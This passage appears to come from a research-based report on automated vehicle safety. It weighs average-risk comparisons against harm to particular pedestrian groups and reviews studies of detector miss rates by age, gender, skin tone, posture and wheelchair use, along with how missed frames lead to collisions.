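The comparison is also misleading if the exposure shares differ. Suppose a fleet drives exactly as human drivers do, but only in districts where group Y does 2% of the walking. Its average risk would be 10.4, which is 13% lower than the citywide figure of 12, although no pedestrian is any safer.

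The arithmetic proves that a system can match the human average without matching human drivers for every group, but it is no evidence that any real system resembles System 1. Finding out whether one does requires data on how often it injures people in each group and how much each group walks where it drives.

### A safety device that harmed children

Carmakers have already sold a device that worked like System 1, the frontal air bag. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) estimates that frontal air bags saved 16,905 drivers and adult or teenage front passengers in the United States between 1987 and 2004. But early air bags made the front seat more dangerous for children. In cars from the 1992 to 1995 model years, IIHS researchers found that deaths among front passengers in frontal crashes were 18% below the expected number overall but 34% above it for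 children under ten, according to MUSC's *Passenger air bags can kill children*.

The crash test was part of the reason, because to pass it an air bag had to cushion an unbelted dummy at 30 mph, which meant inflating fast and hard. Children often slid forward during braking and were too close to the air bag when it inflated. Between 1990 and 2003, 351 children died in frontal crashes in seats with early air bags, and the air bags caused 146 of those deaths. Children were only about 8% of all the passengers who died in such crashes, so a large gain for adults could outweigh the harm to children in the total.

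In 1997 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, allowed a gentler test, and manufacturers made most air bags less forceful. Kahane found that children's risk of dying in a frontal crash was 45% lower with air bags certified under the new test than with the earlier ones. The risk to adults and teenagers did not change significantly, so protecting adults had not required the harm to children.

This shows that a product can save thousands of lives and still endanger an identifiable group for years. We can't infer from it how likely the same pattern is in automated driving, where the causes of harm would be quite different. Parents could at least move their children to the back seat, but a pedestrian whom a car fails to detect has no such option.

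### How large a gain would protect every group?

If the average gain is large enough, it protects every group above a certain size, however unevenly the system performs. To see why, assume the worst case, in which all the harm that the system still causes falls on one group. Even then, the group can be worse off than before only if

$$\frac{R_{\text{system}}}{R_{\text{human}}} > \frac{w_g h_g}{R_{\text{human}}}$$

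where $h_g$ is the group's risk from human drivers. The right-hand side is the share of today's harm that the group suffers. Group Y suffers 3 of every 12 deaths, or 25%, so a system that cut the average by at least 75% could not leave group Y worse off, even if everyone it killed belonged to group Y. System 3 cuts the average by 65%, so its average alone would not have been enough to reassure anyone in group Y.

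Waymo's safety record is a serious point in favour of judging systems by their average. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, reports that Waymo's cars have injured 93% fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have over the same distance. A group could be worse off only if it suffers less than 7% of the pedestrian injuries that human drivers cause where Waymo operates. In the national hospital records described earlier, people aged 65 and over made up 17% of the pedestrians admitted, and children under 15 about 12%. If those shares hold in Waymo's cities, and each group meets Waymo's cars as often as it meets other traffic, neither age group as a whole can be at higher risk of injury from Waymo.

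Wheelchair users, who account for under 2% of pedestrian deaths, are too small a group for this guarantee to cover, as are narrower groups such as children walking after dark. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the gain is smaller. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* reports that an independent IIHS study found 81% fewer injury crashes of all kinds. If the reduction for pedestrians were also 81%, the threshold would be 19%, and the guarantee would cover neither of the two age groups.

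Many safety claims average over everyone on the road, including the people inside cars, and pedestrians are a minority of those who die. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines US road deaths falling from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, with every remaining victim a child hit by a speeding robotaxi in a school-zone crosswalk. He stresses that he doesn't expect this, but total deaths could fall by 75% without any fall in pedestrian deaths, because the 7,522 pedestrians who died in 2022 were only about 19% of all road deaths.

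### The cost of waiting

The best-known argument against demanding much more than parity with human drivers comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 possible futures they modelled. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, are about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070 because they went on sale 20 years later. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every future the researchers modelled.

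Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model calculates what follows from its user's assumptions about how fast the cars improve and how fast they spread, so its results aren't forecasts. Part of the case for early release is that cars learn from the miles they drive. If companies can improve them just as well in simulation or with small test fleets, that part of the case is weaker. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, an automated vehicle company, though RAND states that this had no influence on the work.

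The two scenarios count total deaths, and a rule that admits any system at least 10% safer than human drivers would admit System 1, which is 12.5% safer on average. Whether waiting harms the group at higher risk therefore depends on which system is delayed. For every 100 million miles walked, holding back System 3 would lead to 7.2 more deaths in group X and 0.6 more in group Y. Blocking it because of its unequal ratio would make group Y less safe for the sake of equality. Holding back System 1 would lead to 4.5 more deaths in group X but 3 fewer in group Y. Waiting would still increase total deaths, but releasing System 1 would make group X safer and group Y less safe.

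Koopman and Widen similarly object that a company releasing an immature system may expose today's road users to more risk for the benefit of future ones, and that those benefits may never arrive. This objection is weak against a system that already makes today's road users much safer.

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, bases his argument on such a system, citing Waymo's report of 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. He also notes that about 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes his comparison with medical trials, which researchers stop early when a treatment works so well that continuing to give anyone a placebo would be wrong. It also presents the opposite view, from a book on automated driving, that a drug trial with as many deaths as automated vehicles have caused would have been halted.

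The second comparison is weak because deaths in a drug trial count against the drug only if they exceed those in the comparison group. But Slotkin's comparison has a relevant drawback, since a trial that stops early has fewer patients in each subgroup and so provides less evidence about whether the treatment harms some groups.

The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* questions how many lives are at stake in the near term. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox have fewer than 4,000 robotaxis between them, in a country with 285 million registered vehicles. At the national rate of about one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have caused roughly three deaths over the 220 million miles that Slotkin's figures cover. A short pause in today's service would therefore lead directly to few additional deaths. Slowing the fleet's growth would lead to more, but estimates of how many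 depend on forecasts. The article also lists roundabouts, street lights and speed enforcement as proven measures that cities can take in the meantime, though a city could take these measures and allow robotaxis too.

### Is the human bar too low?

Some road safety campaigners accept that automated cars could save many lives but think matching human drivers is too low a target. Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, compares that target to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. His organisation, Families for Safe Streets, proposes that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never less safe under any set of operating conditions, such as particular roads, weather or times of day. In the long term, they would have to be a hundred times safer on average.

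None of the four invented systems would pass, since being ten times safer requires an average of 1.2 or less. By the reasoning above, a tenfold gain would protect any group that suffers at least 10% of today's harm. The rule about conditions would add some protection for people on unlit roads if regulators treated those roads as a separate set of conditions. It would not catch a system that did badly with wheelchair users in all conditions.

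The downside of a tenfold bar depends on what companies can build. Conner cites Waymo's own figures, which are roughly eight to twelve times safer, as early evidence that the bar is achievable. But it would also exclude System 3, which is nearly three times safer than human drivers on average and safer for both groups. If a company could build nothing better for ten years, both groups would be less safe under the higher standard during that time.

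Koopman prefers separate thresholds. A system would have to be no worse than human drivers on average, add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, and meet further conditions such as obeying traffic law. Exceeding one threshold could not make up for missing another, but once a system met them all, nobody should hold it back for being imperfect. This overlaps with RAND's position, since Kalra thought the right standard probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

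The threshold for each group is the hardest to check. If wheelchair users make up at most 2% of pedestrian deaths, and pedestrians 19% of road deaths, human drivers kill at most about one wheelchair user per 20 billion miles. Injuries are more frequent, so their rates could be compared sooner, but for groups this small, regulators will have to rely largely on tests of what the perception system detects.

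## Which pedestrians do vision models miss most often?

Of the groups researchers have compared, detectors miss children most consistently. In the largest test by age, eight detectors missed 44% of children and 24% of adults on average. Studies of skin tone, which has had more press attention, disagree about which group detectors miss more, and most of the gaps are small. The tests described here provide no comparable figure for wheelchair users.

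These tests mostly ran research detectors on single camera images. A car that has lidar and many successive images of the same person will probably miss fewer people, and the gaps between groups may be different. The tests also do not show whether a miss would lead to a collision.

### Children

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) was an early test of how miss rates differ by age. Brandão took the published results of 33 detection methods on photographs of people in streets and other urban places, and labelled each person as a child or an adult and as male or female. Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including the best 24. For those 24, the miss rate for children averaged 7 percentage points higher than the rate for adults, or 1.4 times as high.

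Every method was tested on the same few children, so that near-unanimous result is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 7% of the 589 people in the test were children, or about 41, so a gap of 7 points amounts to roughly three children. Brandão's significance test (p = 0.043) treats the methods as the sample, so it supports the claim that these methods share a weakness on these particular children but is little evidence about children in general. Brandão also did all the labelling alone, and the photographs don't show driving scenes. Only two of the methods were deep neural networks, as all the later detectors in this section are. Their gap was larger, at 11 points.

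The test by Li and colleagues is much stronger. They ran eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street scenes, three European and one American. Two annotators independently labelled the age and gender of pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobscured, and an arbitrator settled their disagreements. Of the 20,115 people with an age label, 591 were children.

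Detectors missed children more often than adults in all 32 combinations of detector and image set, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of them. The table shows the percentage of each group that each detector missed. The skin-tone columns, discussed below, cover only the American images.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Light-skinned people | Dark-skinned people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
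| *General object detectors* | | | | |
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| *Pedestrian-specific detectors* | | | | |
| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| **Average** | **23.75** | **43.89** | **30.15** | **29.71** |

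The detectors' miss rate was on average 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults, but that average combines two very different kinds of detector. General detectors, which also find cars and traffic lights, missed about 9% of adults and 35% of children. Pedestrian-specific detectors missed about 38% and 53%. So the group that did better on adults had the wider gap. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, for example, missed about one adult in twenty and more than one child in four.

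Choosing a detector for its small gap would still be a mistake. CSP has the smallest gap in the table, at 12.7 points, but it missed almost twice as many children as Faster R-CNN. Brandão noticed the same thing in the older methods, the best of which missed children 1.83 times as often as adults but still found more children than the next-best method.

Li and colleagues report that the detection gap between children and adults widens from 22.45 percentage points by day to 25.48 at night. Both figures are larger than the overall gap of 20.14 because about 26% of the adults were in night images, where detectors do worse, compared with only 12% of the children. If both groups had appeared at night equally often, the overall gap would have been about 23 points.

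All eight detectors missed children more often than adults at night, but the evidence that the gap widens at night is rather weak. It widened for five detectors, including all four general ones, and narrowed for three. Judging from the night-time percentages, the night images included only 71 children, so each detector's miss rate for them is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The rain figures are even weaker. Every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that those images included only 20 children.

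A simulator avoids this shortage of children. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) used the CARLA simulator to fill a town with one type of pedestrian at a time, in five densities of fog. In these scenes, DETR, a transformer-based detector, did worse on children than on adults, but the difference disappeared for pedestrians close to the car.

That would be reassuring if it held on real roads, since nearby pedestrians are in the most danger. But the comparison by distance used DETR's average confidence in the people it detected, which leaves out anyone it missed. It also used only three computer-generated human figures in each group.

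### Women at night

The eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed 21.52% of women and 20.32% of men overall, a difference that was not statistically significant. By day the two rates were almost identical, at 17.32% and 17.24%. At night the detectors missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men. All eight missed a higher share of women than men at night, and for six of them the difference was significant.

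The 3.4-point gap between women and men at night is much smaller than the gap for children, and its cause is unclear. Women are shorter on average and so take up less of the image, but that should also make them harder to detect by day. Clothing could contribute if women's clothes stood out less against a dark street. The detectors missed men slightly more often than women in the highest-contrast images, which fits this explanation, but the annotators didn't label clothing, so nobody can test it with these data.

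Other studies provide little further evidence of a gender gap. Brandão found that 24 of 33 methods missed women more often than men, but the average difference of about one percentage point was not significant. Gender also made little difference in the simulator. Human drivers kill more than twice as many male pedestrians as female pedestrians, so if the gap persists in real vehicles, it would harm the group that human drivers endanger less.

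### The skin-tone result that reversed

Concern about skin tone goes back to *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019). The paper used BDD100K, a large collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and grouped pedestrians as light-skinned (types 1 to 3 on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale) or dark-skinned (types 4 to 6). Its main comparison covered 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people, all large in the image.

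One study scored eight detectors by average precision, which rises when a detector finds more people and falls when it produces more false alarms. When a detection counted only if the detector's box and the annotator's box overlapped by at least 75%, the average score was 67.1 for light-skinned people and 55.9 for dark-skinned people. Under the usual 50% rule, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4.

The detectors found dark-skinned people about as often as light-skinned people, but drew the boxes around them less accurately. A box slightly off to one side can meet the usual standard and fail the strict one, even though the car would still have detected the person. Some of the inaccuracy may come from differences in labelling. BDD100K's boxes often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while the boxes in the models' training photographs generally don't.

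An appendix to the same paper weakens the result further. Wilson and colleagues tested the eight models on a larger part of BDD100K, with 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people who were not in the models' training data. The gap vanished at 75% overlap, with scores of 62.0 and 62.2, and at 50% dark-skinned people scored 2.5 points higher. When the team removed people who were partly hidden, a gap of 3.5 points returned at 75% overlap. They thought that either sampling error or differences between the two sets of images could explain the mismatch. The paper's headline result comes from the smaller test, although the larger one deserves more weight.

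Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that darker-skinned people are at a disadvantage in low light, but its night-time scores were better for dark-skinned people. The night images included only 15 dark-skinned people.

The question made headlines again in August 2023. The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues, then titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported a 7.52% disadvantage for dark-skinned people. The revised paper reports that light-skinned people were instead missed more often, by an average of 0.44 percentage points.

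The night-time result reversed too. Pathiraja and colleagues, citing the first version, describe darker-skinned people as more likely to go undetected, especially at night. In the revision, the detectors missed 47.17% of light-skinned people and 44.01% of dark-skinned people at night, although, judging by the percentages, those images included only 119 dark-skinned people.

It isn't clear what caused the change. New labels are an unlikely explanation, because the 3,513 skin-tone labels came from Wilson's team, which had collected them years earlier. A different selection from the same eight detectors wouldn't explain it either, because the largest gap against dark-skinned people in the revised figures is CSP's 3.4 points, so no average of them could reach 7.52. The miss rates must have changed, perhaps because the revised paper's team ran the detectors differently or corrected how it matched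 boxes to people. The paper's discussion of threats to its validity doesn't mention the earlier figure.

The revised result is more believable because it agrees with Wilson's larger test, which used the same labelled people and similar detectors. On average, the four general detectors missed light-skinned people 2.5 points more often than dark-skinned people, and the only three statistically significant gaps were among these four detectors.

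Three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors showed the opposite tendency, but they missed between 43% and 65% of all people in the American images. Khoshkdahan and colleagues note that their copies of ALFNet, CSP and MGAN were trained on CityPersons, a set of daytime European street scenes. If Li's copies were too, these detectors were tested on images very unlike their training data, and their skin-tone results tell us little about a detector fit for use. The average of 0.44 points is therefore not very informative, because it combines opposite tendencies that happen to cancel out, and a different mix of detectors would have produced a different average.

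Whether a detector does better on lighter-skinned or darker-skinned people can depend on the choice of photographs. Pathiraja and colleagues tested DETR on FACET, a general collection of 32,000 photographs in which annotators had recorded people's apparent skin tone on a ten-step scale. DETR did best on the lightest tone and worst on the darkest, and it generally still did better on lighter tones when the team sampled each tone equally. But when the team kept only photographs in which everybody had the same skin tone, DETR did better on darker-skinned people by every measure except its confidence in correct detections.

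The first of those results also depends on a score averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, so it reflects both missed people and poorly drawn boxes around detected people. Lighter-skinned people had the advantage in well-lit photographs, but there was no significant difference in dim ones, so darkness did not make things worse for dark-skinned people.

In the simulator, skin tone mattered little when two pedestrians wore similar clothes, though the team could compare only one figure of each tone. The team suggests this is because DETR uses the whole body, most of which is clothed. Face detectors cannot use clothing, and *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports that dark-skinned people were at a disadvantage in all the earlier face-detection studies it reviews. Tests of pedestrian detectors have so far not shown the similar disadvantage that people expected. A gap of a few points in either direction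 remains possible, since every test on driving images draws on fewer than 900 dark-skinned people.

### Posture and hidden bodies

Personal traits are hard to label, so these samples are small. Khoshkdahan and colleagues avoided the problem by studying posture. Their images, from 31 European cities, already had 17 joints marked on each person, so a program could determine the posture of all 194,909 pedestrians. It classified legs as straight, for example, if neither knee bent by more than 12 degrees and the legs were close together.

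Eight detectors, including two sizes of YOLOv12 (a general detector released in 2025), missed 22% of the pedestrians on average in a test at a confidence threshold of 0.25. They missed people with straight legs 6.8 percentage points more often than people with bent or spread legs, and people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the car, and 6.3 points more often than people facing away.

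The side view matters most for safety because it is the view a car's camera records when somebody crosses in front of it. The result for legs is harder to interpret. Khoshkdahan and colleagues take straight legs to mean that a person is standing still, perhaps waiting at a crossing. But a walker's legs also pass close together in every stride, so a detector that misses someone in one image may find them more easily a fraction of a second later.

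Hiding part of the body had a much larger effect. When a joint in the lower body was hidden, the miss rate was 21.1 points higher on average, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. These figures suggest that detectors rely heavily on legs, although they don't isolate the effect of each joint, because a parked car that hides someone's ankles will often hide their knees as well. That reliance could be a particular problem for children, since a parked car hides more of a child than of an adult, but the study didn't label age.

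A hidden left hip raised the miss rate by 25.8 percentage points for the small YOLOv12, but by only 5.7 for a version of Cascade R-CNN trained on pedestrians. That version also had the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest average gaps in the posture comparison. In the comparison of children and adults, however, the detectors with the fewest misses had the widest gaps. Developers therefore can't infer how fair a detector is from its overall miss rate.

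Extra training had mixed effects too. After the researchers trained the small YOLOv12 further on street scenes, the effect of a hidden hip fell to 16.4 points. But the gap between side and rear views of people grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points, and at this threshold the detector missed slightly more people overall.

### Wheelchairs, walking aids and clothing

Wheelchair users differ from most pedestrians in several of these ways at once. They sit lower, their knees are bent, and the chair may hide part of their legs. None of the studies above labelled them. Li and colleagues say disability is hard to identify consistently in images from a vehicle. According to *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026), the main driving datasets, including Waymo's public one, label people as pedestrians without recording whether they use a mobility aid. Without such labels, an auditor can't calculate a miss rate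 for wheelchair users. Some benchmarks also leave seated people out of the score.

To fill part of this gap, Liu and colleagues built a dataset of more than 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. Its nine categories include someone pushing an empty wheelchair and someone resting on a walker. Of the seven detectors they trained on it, Faster R-CNN had the highest average precision at 50% overlap, 73.9.

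That score doesn't show how often a car would miss a wheelchair user. The detectors had to tell the nine categories apart, so one that found a wheelchair user but put her in the wrong category lost marks as if it had made a detection error. The people in the images were also graduate students who don't use mobility aids in daily life, recorded on a single day by a camera on a four-metre pole in a university car park. A detector that did well on those images could still fail to detect a real mobility aid user at a crossing, seen from the height of a car.

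Other collections have different limits. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), a paper on traffic-light equipment, describes an earlier set of over 17,000 images that includes wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals. Liu and colleagues also mention a synthetic set with wheelchairs and canes.

Wheelchairs vary a lot in shape, and a person or a bag can hide the parts that make one recognisable. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, point out that existing datasets record only whether a wheelchair is present. They collected 467 images to test whether models can tell the types apart. The models did well on clear images and worse on strongly blurred ones. Knowing the type would help a robotaxi prepare for a passenger,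 but recognising it in a photograph is much easier than finding a wheelchair user on a street.

These studies also leave out clothing, even though it has a large effect on what human drivers see at night. Pathiraja and colleagues suspect that the colour and type of clothes, a raincoat or an umbrella could affect detection. They couldn't test this because their simulator offered only 50 ready-made pedestrians and no easy way to change their clothes.

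### Why the gaps arise

Size is the most likely reason that detectors miss children. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small boxes, and the simulator result, in which the difference disappeared close to the car, also supports this explanation. But neither study compared children with adults of the same height in pixels, so there may be other causes. Brandão suggests that children's postures are more varied, because they run, play and bend down to pick things up.

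Even if size explains the whole gap, the child is in just as much danger. A 1.1-metre child 20 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult 32 metres away, so a detector that needs a certain number of pixels leaves the car 12 metres less in which to react to the child. Size can't explain the posture gaps, however. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis on pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, every gap kept its direction, and the posture gaps changed by less than 1.5 points on average.

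A second possible cause is that detectors train on too few examples of some groups. Children are a minority of the population and are often in school when images are collected. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites other work in which recognition models did worse on under-represented classes. It also cites a study in which detectors that combine ordinary and thermal cameras generalised poorly because of imbalanced data, so adding a sensor doesn't remove the problem if the training images are unbalanced.

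There is little direct evidence that scarcity in the training data causes these gaps. Li and colleagues randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images, and the gap between adults and children hardly changed. This shows that the gap isn't an artefact of having so many more adults in the test, but the detectors may still have seen too few children in training.

Wilson and colleagues changed the training so that errors on dark-skinned people counted three times as much. Under the strict overlap rule, the score for dark-skinned people rose from 53.5 to 58.3 and the score for light-skinned people rose from 59.8 to 63.4, so the gap narrowed only slightly. With only 100 dark-skinned people in the test, this is weak evidence about the gap, but it's encouraging that helping one group didn't harm the other.

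Scarcity in the training data doesn't explain all of the posture results either. Three-quarters of the pedestrians in Khoshkdahan's images had straight arms, but detectors missed them more often than they missed those with a bent elbow. If the training images had a similar mix, the detectors did worse on the group that was most common in training. Perhaps a bent arm makes a more distinctive outline.

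Low light roughly doubled the average miss rate for adults in Li's test, from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night. Most of the increase came from the pedestrian-specific detectors. ALFNet's miss rate for adults rose from 27% to 65%, while that of Faster R-CNN, a general object detector, rose only from 4.5% to 7.3%. A camera-based detector can therefore still detect most adults at night, and some detectors may fail largely because they were trained on daytime images. Most of the general detectors also used larger networks, so training may not fully explain the difference.

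Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy and fairness can improve together, since detectors missed fewer people and generally had smaller gaps between groups in better light. However, they compared the same detectors under different conditions, so their results can't show that retraining a detector to be fairer will preserve its accuracy. They also propose brightening images before the detector sees them, but this can't recover a person if the camera recorded almost nothing of them.

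Miss rates at night may be too low, because annotators working from camera images can mark only the people they can see. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road may not be visible in the image, and then counts as neither detected nor missed. The same applies to somebody completely hidden behind a van. Li and colleagues labelled only people who were mostly unobscured, so their figures describe fairly easy cases.

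### The evidence group by group

Percentage points in the table are differences in miss rate, averaged over detectors.

| Group | Finding | Consistency | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 20 points higher than adults | Same direction for all eight detectors on all four image sets, and in two other studies | Strong that a gap exists, weaker on its size at night (71 children) |
| Women at night | 3 points higher than men | All eight detectors, but one study | Moderate |
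| Women by day | Almost no gap | Direction varies by detector | Moderate |
| Dark-skinned people | No stable gap in how often detectors find them | Direction varies with the detector, the overlap rule and the choice of images | Weak for a gap in either direction (789 people at most in driving images) |
| People seen from the side | 6 points higher than from behind, 3 higher than from the front | All eight detectors for the first comparison, most for the second | Strong, from one very large study |
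| People with straight legs | 7 points higher than with bent or spread legs | All eight detectors | Strong, though a walker's legs change from image to image |
| People with a hidden lower body | 21 points higher per hidden joint | All eight detectors | Strong, though several joints are often hidden together |
| Older people | Not compared, since the age labels were only "child" and "adult" | None | None |
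| Users of wheelchairs and walking aids | No comparable miss rate from a vehicle's viewpoint | None | Very weak |
| People in unusual clothing | Not tested in these studies | None | None |

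## When does a gap in detection become a gap in injuries?

A car can fail to detect a pedestrian in one image and still avoid a collision. It takes several images, or frames, every second, and has to find the person in only some of them, early enough to stop. Whether a group with a higher miss rate also suffers more injuries therefore depends on how long the misses last and how close the car is when they end.

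### From one frame to ten

At night, the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults on average. Suppose a car takes ten frames a second and misses in different frames are independent. The chance of missing someone for a full second is then the miss rate raised to the tenth power, about 1% for a child and 0.006% for an adult. Both risks are small, but the child's is about 175 times the adult's, compared with 1.7 times in a single frame.

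At the opposite extreme, a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame also misses them in the other nine, so the risks stay at 63% and 38%.

A simple model covers the cases in between. If $m$ is the miss rate and $r$ the correlation between one frame and the next, the chance of another miss straight after a miss is $m + r(1-m)$. The chance of missing someone in all of $n$ frames is

$$P = m\,[\,m + r(1-m)\,]^{\,n-1}$$

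| Correlation between frames | Children missed in all ten | Adults missed in all ten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 0.006% | 174 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.3% | 8 |
| 0.8 | 32% | 11% | 2.8 |
| 1 (every miss persists) | 63% | 38% | 1.7 |

As misses become more persistent, the ratio between the groups shrinks, but the gap grows from 1 to 25 percentage points. An auditor who wrongly assumed that misses were independent would underestimate the danger to both groups and greatly overestimate children's relative risk.

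These are averages over eight detectors, and a car runs only one. If each miss were independent, Faster R-CNN would overlook about 0.002% of children for a full second at night, while PRNet would overlook 48%. Both figures are based on only 71 children.

Real misses fall somewhere between independent and fully persistent. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that a detector tends to repeat its mistake when it sees the same object in nearly identical surroundings. In one of their examples, a lidar detector lost a car for three frames, probably because it was far away and its black paint absorbed the laser light. How long an error persists depends on its cause. In a discussion of oncoming cars whose position the software misjudges, *The missing link* (2021) explains that errors due to rain can be treated as independent, but errors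 due to a reflective surface recur in every frame.

The same reasoning probably applies to posture. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors more often miss people whose legs are close together or hidden. A walker's legs soon part again, but someone standing still behind a parked car looks much the same a tenth of a second later.

Tracking software bridges short gaps in detection by storing where an object was. In a worked case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. How soon a tracker should drop an object depends on how much one miss raises the chance of another. In Motro and Ghosh's example, a tracker that treated misses as independent would lower its estimate that the lost car was still there from 99.9% to 11%, while one that allowed for persistent misses would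 lower it only to 87.5%. But no tracker can bridge the gap for a person the detector hasn't yet found, such as a child who has just stepped out from behind a van.

### What a late detection costs

At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.1 metres in a tenth of a second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the limit in Uber's system, it needs 8.8 metres to stop. A delay of 0.3 seconds between detection and braking would add 3.3 metres, for a total stopping distance of about 12 metres.

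Suppose that a child steps out between parked cars at night, 16 metres ahead, and is still in the car's path when it arrives.

| Frames missed before the first detection | Distance covered before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 m | Stops 3.9 m short |
| 3 | 6.7 m | Stops 0.5 m short |
| 4 | 7.8 m | Hits the child at 10 km/h |
| 6 | 10.0 m | Hits the child at 23 km/h |
| 10 | 14.4 m | Hits the child at 36 km/h |

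The car has to find the child by the fourth frame. At the average night-time miss rates, it would miss 16% of children and 2% of adults in all four frames if misses were independent from frame to frame. If the correlation between misses were 0.8, it would miss 50% of children and 25% of adults.

A human driver with a one-second reaction time would hit the child at 27 km/h, the same speed as the system would if it missed seven frames. A system could therefore protect children less well than it protects adults, but still better than a human driver does.

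The percentages in this example are probably too high, because Li's miss rates cover people at all distances who were at least 50 pixels tall, and a child 16 metres away takes up more of the image than most of them. The stopping distances don't depend on the miss rates.

Some systems also wait for several detections before braking, because they can't brake for every false alarm. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake that waits for detections in consecutive scans. In simulation, it braked in only 1.1% of trials where no collision was coming, and in 76% of the collisions it could have avoided. The failures to brake were in slow approaches to a stopped car, so they are not evidence that waiting endangers pedestrians.

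However, detection takes longer on average for a group with a higher miss rate. Suppose the car in the example uses Faster R-CNN, which missed 34% of children and 7% of adults at night, and that its misses are independent from frame to frame. If one detection is enough to trigger braking, the car finds 99% of children and nearly all adults by the fourth frame. If it needs three detections in a row, it confirms 85% of adults in time but only 39% of children.

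Simulations support the idea that long gaps in detection matter more than the overall share of missed frames. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) fed artificial errors into Apollo, an open-source automated driving system. When the car was following another vehicle, detecting it in more than about 75% of frames did not reduce collisions any further. Gap length had a much larger effect, and the car could often cope with a low detection rate if each gap was short.

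Short gaps were more dangerous when a pedestrian crossed the road. In these runs the software detected the person in every frame but sometimes lost the track and treated them as a new object. As the chance of losing the track approached 50% per frame, the system could no longer estimate the person's speed, and it didn't brake. In another test, with a person standing in the road, the car failed even with perfect information, so a better detector would not have helped.

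*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found a similar problem in simulated motorway driving. When the car's perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the car treated it as new and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At 40 km/h, a car would travel nearly 7 metres in that time.

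### What other sensors change

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than it affects a camera. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) compared three camera detectors with three lidar detectors on driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The camera detectors missed 43% to 48% of pedestrians, and the lidar detectors missed 15% to 37%. In most of the analyses, distance and apparent size also affected the lidar detectors less.

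But the lidar detectors were more likely to miss people who were standing, sitting or lying down than people who were moving. Posture had much less effect on the camera detectors. Adding lidar may therefore help a seated person less than it helps someone walking. That is a reason for concern about wheelchair users, though the study didn't test them separately.

Small bodies also return fewer laser points. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a test of roadside lidar, found that a bicycle 20 metres away returned about as many points as a car 40 metres away. A 1.1-metre child has roughly 40% of the frontal area of a 1.75-metre adult with the same proportions. The child should therefore return about 40% as many points at the same distance, which may still be enough for detection at close range.

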